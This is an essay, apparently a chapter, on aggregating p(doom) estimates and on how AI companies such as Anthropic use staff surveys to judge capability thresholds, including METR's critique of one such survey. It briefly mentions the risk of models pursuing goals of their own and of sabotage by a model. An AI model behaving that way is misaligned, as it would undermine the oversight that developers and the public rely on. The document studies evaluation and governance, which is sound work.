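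Even a single person's figure can change greatly with the definition. AI Impacts also reproduces an earlier breakdown in which Wildeford's scenarios for existential risk from AI by 2100 add up to 25%. Human extinction accounts for only 1.2 points, and another 7 are for a future in which AI broadly shares human values but people use it to abuse animals or digital minds. A reader who took the 25% as the chance that everyone dies would overstate Wildeford's estimate of extinction about twentyfold.

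Definitions in the literature are often this broad. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and lasting disempowerment. *Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that many people concerned with the long-term future would count disempowerment by AI as a catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly. Two people who expect the same future could therefore disagree about whether it is doom or a success.

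The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Gleave gave 30–40% assuming a middling effort on AI safety, 60–70% assuming no effort, and 10–20% assuming the best possible effort. In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave 50% if someone creates superintelligence. If Irving thought there was a 60% chance of that happening, superintelligence would contribute 30 percentage points to an unconditional estimate. Readers can't compare Irving's estimate with Hubinger's without knowing how likely Irving thinks superintelligence is.

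### Ten percent a decade and ten percent a century

Ord's 10% covers a hundred years and Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

Ord's estimate works out to a risk of about 0.1% a year, and Hubinger's to at least 1%. If Hubinger's yearly risk lasted for a century, the total would be 65%. The risk is unlikely to be constant, since Hubinger worries about systems that do not exist yet, but the calculation shows why the two 10% estimates should not be averaged together.

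Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* tries to convert published estimates to yearly rates in this way. It has to leave out AI researchers' 10%, because their survey sets no date. Globaia's references also show that AI Impacts has published the round that followed its 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the new round in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers.

A better list would fix the event and the period before asking anyone for a number. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a website that does this. Users choose an event and a time span, such as human extinction within 30 years. They then give the probability that AI is making the event more likely, and the probability of the event in each case. Someone who answers 60%, then 20% if AI is making it more likely and 0.1% if not, has an overall estimate of

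0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 12%.

Another user who also arrives at 12% may have got there differently, and the separate answers show where the two disagree.

### Who gets onto a list

People who think AI will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe have little reason to study the risk, estimate it or be interviewed about it. AI Impacts covers people who work on AI safety, so its list largely leaves out these sceptics. *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask* draws on a search of 392 podcast episodes, many from shows about AI safety, and highlights "striking contrasts", including one guest's estimate of 90–99%. Strong sceptics do get attention, but people with unremarkable views seldom do, so a gap in the middle of a list may be partly due to the compiler's choices.

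PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* combines figures from 22 individuals with four results from groups, including the mean for machine learning researchers. Averaging all the entries would give more than a thousand researchers the same weight as Elon Musk. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, also warns that the people giving these figures use different definitions and often give no time span. For comparison, the list adds familiar dangers such as Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack, which introduce another time span.

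Some entries are based on remarks that gave no number. PauseAI records that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers doom less likely than an asteroid strike, a remark that other compilers have turned into "below 0.01%". More recently, according to Scribner, LeCun called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A compiler using that comparison could set a much higher limit.

People on these lists also influence one another's estimates. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a figure of more than 50% as his personal impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. An average should use personal impressions, because the adjusted figures already reflect other people's opinions, but few people say which kind they are giving.

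### Changing the mix without changing a mind

A list could solve all the problems of definition and still produce an arbitrary mean. Suppose everyone means the same event by the same date, and everyone belongs to either the 2% camp or the 80% camp. If *h* is the high camp's share of the list, the mean is

2% + *h* × 78 points.

| Low camp to high camp | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
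| 90 to 10 | 9.8% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 80 to 20 | 17.6% | 2% | 5.5% |
| 50 to 50 | 41% | 41% | 22% |
| 20 to 80 | 64.4% | 80% | 58% |

Changing the panel from an even split to 80:20 cuts the mean from 41% to 17.6%, although nobody has changed their mind. The panel's makeup also affects the results of the other pooling rules. A company that uses the mean and has promised to act above 10% would act with an 80:20 panel but not with a 90:10 one.

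A change in the mix of respondents can even hide a real change of opinion in the opposite direction. Suppose that over a year the low camp's estimate rises from 2% to 4% and the high camp's from 80% to 85%, while the low camp grows from 50% to 80% of the list. Both camps are more worried, yet the mean falls from 41% to about 20%. With the original mix, it would have risen to 44.5%. To measure a trend, researchers must either ask the same people again or keep each camp's weight fixed.

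The number of people a compiler happened to find in each camp is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the camp deserves.

### The Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published figures cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The organisers did not mention AI in the question, so the answers also cover other dangers.

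Nobody answered below 5%, the median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Critics said this was unsurprising, since people who consider the danger small rarely become leaders in the field. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then reported their agreement as that of the field's leading thinkers. Another named five schools of thought that the guest list might have missed. An attendee replied that about half of them were "decently" represented. The organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group, but doubted that the memos had influenced them much, partly because many had probably answered before reading any.

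If the organisers had invited 59 more people who all put the risk at 1%, the mean would have been about 18% and the median 3%. The original figures are a reasonable description of the people who answered, but as estimates of the risk, or of what experts in general think of it, they depend on who was invited.

The survey also asked whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The near-neutral mean of −0.14 for work against a takeover by misaligned AI hid a disagreement. People who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. Two equal groups averaging +0.50 and −0.78, for example, would produce the same mean. If enough of the summit's guests had expected it by 2032, the mean would have shown support for the work.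 The question's wording may also have divided people, as one critic suspected that some had imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one.

### An audience at Harvard

A month later, 89 of the roughly 180 people at a Harvard University book talk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk, compared with 34% among the summit's leaders. The speaker was Nate Soares, whose book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, reports the audience's answers.

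We can't safely conclude that the public is more worried than the specialists. The Harvard question had no deadline and included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% of them agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Two years of AI progress may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

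After the talk the mean was 56.9%. The study compares the same people before and after, so this rise reflects changed answers. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so reporting the midpoints of those ranges would show a rise of 20 points, although the mean rose by only about six. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If the audience had been made up of experts, the average might therefore have stayed level or fallen after the same talk.

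### Whether such numbers mean anything

Many critics think that better lists would not help, because the figures on them have no basis. Scribner reports that Hinton, whose own estimate was still 10–20% in August 2026, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk makes the same complaint and adds that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

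Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a probability can rest on past cases, as in car insurance, or on a reliable theory. Estimates of asteroid risk have some of both, because astronomers can work out the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so its risk estimates rest on the forecaster's personal judgement.

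Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is little evidence of how well they estimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure which is better from their scores, one would need about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score. This is a strong objection to trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It is a weaker objection to trusting a choice between 2% and 80%, where the main obstacle to judging forecasters is the lack of similar events to test them on.

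Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging helps, since forecasters may share biases. They suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They conclude that governments should ignore averages from surveys of researchers and should not restrict AI development based on such numbers.

One reply is that probabilities make people accountable. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy even when the events are unique or rare. Stated probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress, which is an advantage over vague warnings. However, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no visible connection with long-range views.

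A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a more basic objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Declining to pay for protection also implies a probability, as Friedman and Zeckhauser argue of any choice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which avoids the problem when such policies are enough. For expensive measures, a government needs at least a rough estimate, though the critics are right that it should not take that estimate from the average of a list.

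Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two sides. Lohn argues that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but that a single probability hides how much of it reflects ignorance. Lohn's example is a die on which you have seen only three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but it could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the sides you haven't seen.

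Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Two experts may both say 25%, though one has solid evidence on both sides and the other has almost none on either. The answers would make a list of p(doom) figures much more informative but, like the probabilities themselves, would not settle an expensive decision. Lohn also recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and concedes that the extra answers would be attempts "to quantify the unknowable" too.

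### Asking 241 language models

Lohn warns that experts who have read the same articles are not independent sources of evidence. The warning applies especially to language models, which learn from much of the same text. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's general question about extinction or similar disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Each model answered five times at every available reasoning setting.

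| Who answered | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 0% to 70% |
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 4.6 points | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The standard deviation of the models' answers is a fifth of that of the researchers' answers. Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent judgements, and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes a model's behaviour. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If Kauk is right, each model's answer is in effect already an average, which hides the disagreement among the people who wrote the text. Someone who asks five chatbots and gets about 10% from each may wrongly conclude that experts agree.

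Two findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but gave wider ranges of uncertainty. Kauk raises the possibility that models are beginning to understand their own abilities, but says that the data cannot show this. Newer models may simply share more training text, including the published surveys. Researchers could test this by keeping such estimates out of a model's training and seeing whether its answer changes. The study also used only one prompt, in English, and a model's output does not necessarily reflect a belief.

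Counting the models as extra experts would therefore be a mistake. Adding them to the 1,321 researchers would lower the mean from 16.2% to 15.3% and probably raise the median above 5%, mostly by counting human opinions that are already in print a second time. It would also create false precision. If the 241 answers were independent, their mean would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. But when the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* sources are worth only

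*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth two. Nobody knows the real correlation, because nobody knows the true risk from which to measure the errors. A model can still be useful if it supplies an argument or a fact that the human assessors have missed, since they can check that for themselves and revise their own estimates.

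## Voting on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A company with a new model has to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, whereas readers of a survey can leave a disagreement about AI unresolved. When test results are no longer enough to decide, the company may ask its own staff, but if they can choose from only a few answers, their responses can leave out most of what they know.

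### What a yes or a no leaves out

Suppose sixteen employees each think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the lowest answer on their questionnaire is "below 50%". All sixteen choose it, so the company can truthfully report a vote of 16 to 0 that the model has not crossed the threshold. The vote would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 1%. If the company has promised to act on any chance above 10%, it should act in the 40% case but not in the 1% case, and it can't tell from the vote which case it is in.

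Votes can even rank two panels in the opposite order from their mean estimates. If nine of sixteen people put the probability that a model has crossed the threshold at 51% and seven put it at 1%, they vote 9 to 7 that it has, with a mean estimate of 29%. A panel that votes unanimously against can have a higher mean, for example if every member says 40%.

### How often one vote decides

On a panel of fifteen, a vote is pivotal when the other fourteen people divide seven to seven. If each of them independently votes yes with probability *q*, the chance of this is

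3,432 × *q*⁷ × (1 − *q*)⁷,

where 3,432 is the number of ways to choose seven people out of fourteen. When the others are evenly inclined (*q* = 50%), the chance is 21%. When each has only a 30% chance of voting yes, it falls to 6%. A member who has no idea how the others lean, and who considers every total from 0 to 14 equally likely, should put it at one in fifteen, or about 7%.

These figures depend on what somebody knows about the panel before the vote. When the camps are known, a member's chance of being pivotal is often 0% or 100%. An eleventh member who joins the ten assessors is certain to be pivotal. If ten members of a panel of fifteen belong firmly to one camp, no member is pivotal.

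The organisers of a close vote can change the result by inviting one different person, rewording the question or asking one member to reconsider. If the vote is 8 to 7, any one of the eight could reverse it by switching, whereas eight people would have to switch to reverse a vote of 15 to 0.

### The case for a majority

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are two options, majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions:

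- It gives a result for every combination of votes, though the result may be a tie.
- It counts all voters equally.
- It treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to every voter, so if the vote is tied and one person moves towards yes, yes wins.

These requirements are sensible for an election with two candidates, but treating both options alike is hard to defend when the vote is about a capability threshold. A company that wrongly declares a threshold crossed pays for safeguards it didn't need and may delay a product, while a company that wrongly declares the threshold not crossed may release a dangerous model without safeguards. If one mistake is worse than the other, the company has a reason to use a rule that favours one verdict.

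The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued in 1785 that majorities tend to be right. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above 50%, and the voters make their mistakes independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With fifteen voters, the majority is right 79% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and 95% of the time if each is right 70% of the time.

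If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This can happen even when the voters have a good overall record. Employees might be right 95% of the time about models that have not crossed a threshold, since "not yet" has always been the correct answer, but only 30% of the time about the first model that has. The majority of a fifteen-person panel would then recognise that model 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single member.

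Colleagues at one company are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. They use the same model with the same tools, hear the same stories about it and share an interest in the company's success. In the extreme case, the sixteen people at 40% all rely on the same evidence. If that evidence justifies 40%, four in ten of the models they judge this way will have crossed the threshold, and all sixteen people will have voted wrongly on each of those models. Adding sixty colleagues with the same evidence would not change the result.

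In a large group, a nearly even split suggests that Condorcet's assumptions don't hold. If 1,000 independent voters were each 60% likely to be right, the chance that fewer than 550 voted correctly would be below one in a thousand.

Voting does have a practical advantage over averaging, which is that nobody can gain extra influence by exaggerating.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

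Let *M* be the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the cost of the right decision. If the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, and applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The safeguards are therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. In the earlier example, where protection cost 30 and the possible loss was 100, a false alarm wastes 30 and a miss loses 70 more than protection would have cost, so the cutoff is again 30%. A questionnaire whose lowest answer is "below 50%" suits only a company that considers a missed danger no worse than a false alarm.

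A company that collects votes has to translate this cutoff into a number of yes votes. Suppose fifteen people vote independently. If the model has crossed the threshold, each has a 40% chance of noticing and voting yes. If it has not, each has a 5% chance of voting yes by mistake. Before the vote, the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. It considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm.

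| Safeguards apply if | Chance of catching a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm if there is none | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| all fifteen vote yes | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1.80 |
| a majority votes yes | 21% | almost 0% | 1.42 |
| at least three vote yes | 97% | 4% | 0.08 |
| anybody votes yes | 99.95% | 54% | 0.43 |

Applying the safeguards without a vote would give an average loss of 0.80, so in this example a majority vote is worse than no vote. The best rule requires three yes votes out of fifteen, because the probability of a crossing is 4% with two yes votes and 34% with three, and the cutoff is 10%. The best number of votes would be different if people raised more false alarms or shared their evidence, and a company can only guess at these accuracy figures, but there is no general reason to expect that number to be eight, the smallest majority.

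Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense when a false alarm is worse than a missed detection. Many courts require a jury to be unanimous before it convicts, because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. A company that applied safeguards only after a unanimous vote would similarly be presuming that a model is below the threshold until every voter agrees that it has crossed it.

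Under a rule of "any credible yes", one person with a good reason is enough to count the threshold as crossed. This suits a small panel whose members know different things, since one of them may have seen the model do something the others haven't seen. On a large panel, somebody will probably vote yes by mistake. The rule also doesn't constrain managers who want to release the model much if they can decide which yes votes are credible after reading them.

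"Cannot rule it out" puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe. If the company asked the sixteen people at 40% whether they could rule out a crossing, all of them would say no, and the safeguards would apply. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4. It no longer felt comfortable ruling out that the model needed stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, though it still felt able to do so for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

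This rule also needs a number, because nobody can prove that the probability of a crossing is zero. If the company defines "ruled out" as a probability below 10%, the rule is the same as the cutoff, except that a lack of evidence counts in favour of safeguards. If it gives no number, one employee may rule out a crossing they consider 30% likely, while another refuses to rule out one they consider 1% likely.

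### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it when it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic explains in the model's *System Card* (2026) that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that people could no longer assess and reduce the risks in time. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic would have to show in writing how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own.

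Automated tests could no longer rule this ability out. The model scored 0.61 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic would have been confident that it fell short if it had scored below 0.60. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast with the help of an experimental setup. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast.

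The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks) would be more than 50% likely to turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The first answers were:

| First answer | Number of staff |
|---|---|
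| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16 believing the model could become such a replacement.

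Taken at face value, the first answers are consistent with a mean probability anywhere between 16% and 66%. The mean would be 16% if the eleven meant 0% and the five meant 50%, and 66% if the eleven meant just under 50% and the five meant 100%. The revised answers, all sixteen of them "below 50%", are consistent with any mean from 0% to just under 50%. If Anthropic had used a cutoff of 10%, the first answers would have shown that the mean was above it, but the revised answers would not have shown whether it was above or below.

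The sixteen may not have disagreed in February, because each was asked about research in their own field. If the model could do an entry-level job in some fields but not in others, both the eleven and the five could have been right. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would be enough, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many, from most or all parts of the company.

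The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, and the chief executive made the decision, using the survey as evidence rather than as a binding vote. They decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic called its case for that conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard required if the model had crossed the threshold, so the decision made less practical difference than it might have.

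### What METR objected to

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, criticised how Anthropic had used the survey. The lowest answer available was "below 50%", which METR considered a significant problem because that reply could mean any probability between 0% and 50%. METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions accurately, since its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about how AI affects people's work.

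METR rated three other problems as minor. The questionnaire had only sixteen answers. Its wording may have encouraged low estimates, since the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only the answers that implied more risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed those five people hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

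Anthropic's follow-up deserves more weight than METR gave it, because it could only lower the number of yes answers. Suppose that one answer in five, on either side, rests on a misunderstanding that a conversation would correct. If Anthropic talked only to the five people who answered yes, it would expect to end with four yes answers. If it talked to all sixteen respondents, it would also expect about two of the other eleven to change to yes, for a total of about six. Conflicting answers were a good reason to contact people, but Anthropic could have checked the eleven for conflicts too. Respondents estimated that the model had raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, and anyone who answered "unlikely" but reported a very large gain also gave answers that needed explaining.

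One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

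Anthropic's risk report had also left out the word "modest", which the questionnaire used to describe the improvements to the model's tools. This made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, and published a second version of its review that accounts for the corrections.

Another objection is to the threshold itself. AI might run all the experiments while people choose the direction of the research. Every employee could then correctly say that the model can't fully replace a researcher, even though AI progress might have sped up enormously.

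METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but allowed it without removing anything.

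The conclusion was probably right, but that doesn't show that the survey was a reliable way to reach it. A company has to decide whether to release a model before the public has spent months using it, so the evidence available beforehand has to be good enough.

### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed eighteen people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic did not follow up on any answers this time, but it wrote that it suspected doing so would lower the numbers, as it had for the previous model. Like the earlier selective follow-up, that assumption pushes the result down.

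Five out of eighteen is almost the same share as the five out of sixteen who at first gave such answers for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was much more capable. We can't conclude that opinion stayed the same, because the panels may have been made up of different people and a single answer changes the share by about six percentage points.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Questions about entry-level jobs bear only indirectly on this threshold. The company relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, which was based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It conceded that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible",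 meaning that outsiders can't easily check the reasons for the judgement.

Anthropic described the survey as consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that the company should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being one, and thought they did not. This is a fair criticism of the survey, since some employees might well fail to notice a real replacement. Anthropic had other grounds for its verdict, including a list of the model's mistakes. In one case, the user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote.

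In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable in the relevant respects than Mythos Preview. Comparing a new model with an old one is easier than judging the new model against a threshold, but any mistake in judging the old model carries over to the new one.

### The verdict of August 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, also covered Model 2, an unreleased model that staff were already using heavily. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged the doubling threshold not yet met. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The verdict was the same as before, so the statement about confidence was the main new information.

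The report did include a new test with a numerical mark. Zvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic collected problems that had come up inside the company and that people had since solved, left out those Mythos Preview could reliably handle, and measured how often a model found the cause of the rest. Model 2 did so 62.8% of the time and Mythos Preview 54.8%. Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model able to fully substitute for its research staff. Readers can dispute the 85% mark, but they can see how far Model 2 is from it, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show.

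The same report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes a description of this decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The label "low" does not show that disagreement. Zvi was inclined to call the risk "medium", and doubted that the three labels had strict definitions. People's labels may therefore not show whether they agree about the probability.

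### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have also published more about who makes these decisions than about how they make them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) relies on early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. Company governance bodies then review the response. Neither framework sets out a voting rule for these bodies, so an outsider can't tell whether a decision was unanimous or whether one more objection would have changed it.

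OpenAI has sometimes taken precautions because it could not rule out a danger. In July 2025 it applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its framework. If a panel had voted on whether Astra probably had such capabilities, the majority might have said no.

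At all three companies, the people who make or approve the final decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Outside review can help, but it isn't automatic. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### How to run the next survey

A company that wants to use its employees' judgement can avoid most of these problems at little cost:

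1. **Set the cutoff from the costs.** The company should state how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and derive the probability at which it will act. People will argue about the ratio, but any rule implies one.
2. **Fix the decision rule before anyone answers.** The rule should cover ties, missing answers and results too close to call. Anthropic already does something similar for one set of virology tasks, where a score below 50% rules a danger out, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between them calls for more evidence.
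3. **Choose the panel in advance.** Heavy users know the model best but may do work that is unusually easy to automate. The company should publish how it chose people and how long they had used the model.
4. **Ask for probabilities, separately and in neutral words.** METR suggests either letting people enter any percentage or adding an option such as "below 1%". If a threshold has several parts, people should also judge the threshold as a whole, because majorities on the parts can contradict the majority on the conclusion.
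5. **Follow up all answers alike.** Everyone should get the same clarifying questions, whatever they answered, and the company should keep the original answers.
6. **Publish the count.** This means the probabilities before and after the follow-up, the number of people who did not answer, and how many changed answers would have reversed the verdict.

The decision rule can use either the mean estimate or the number of people whose estimates are above the cutoff. The mean uses more information, but one or two people on a small panel can move it by exaggerating. Counting people is less vulnerable to exaggeration, but requiring a simple majority amounts to comparing the median with the cutoff, and the median is unstable when opinion is split. Requiring fewer people, such as three out of fifteen, may be better when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

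Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a rule. Anthropic ran a trial of how well Claude Opus 4.6 helped experts plan the construction of a virus. It had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, so that a model would have to be more helpful to set off the warning. The participants averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change made no difference. Readers can confirm this because Anthropic published both thresholds.

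For the survey on Opus 4.6, an account of this kind would have taken only a few sentences: "At first, eleven of sixteen staff put the chance below 50% and five did not. We followed up with only those five, after which fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. A majority yes would have required four more people to say yes at first, and nine after the follow-up." Under a rule of "any credible yes", one yes after the follow-up would have been enough, so the missing answer could have decided the result.
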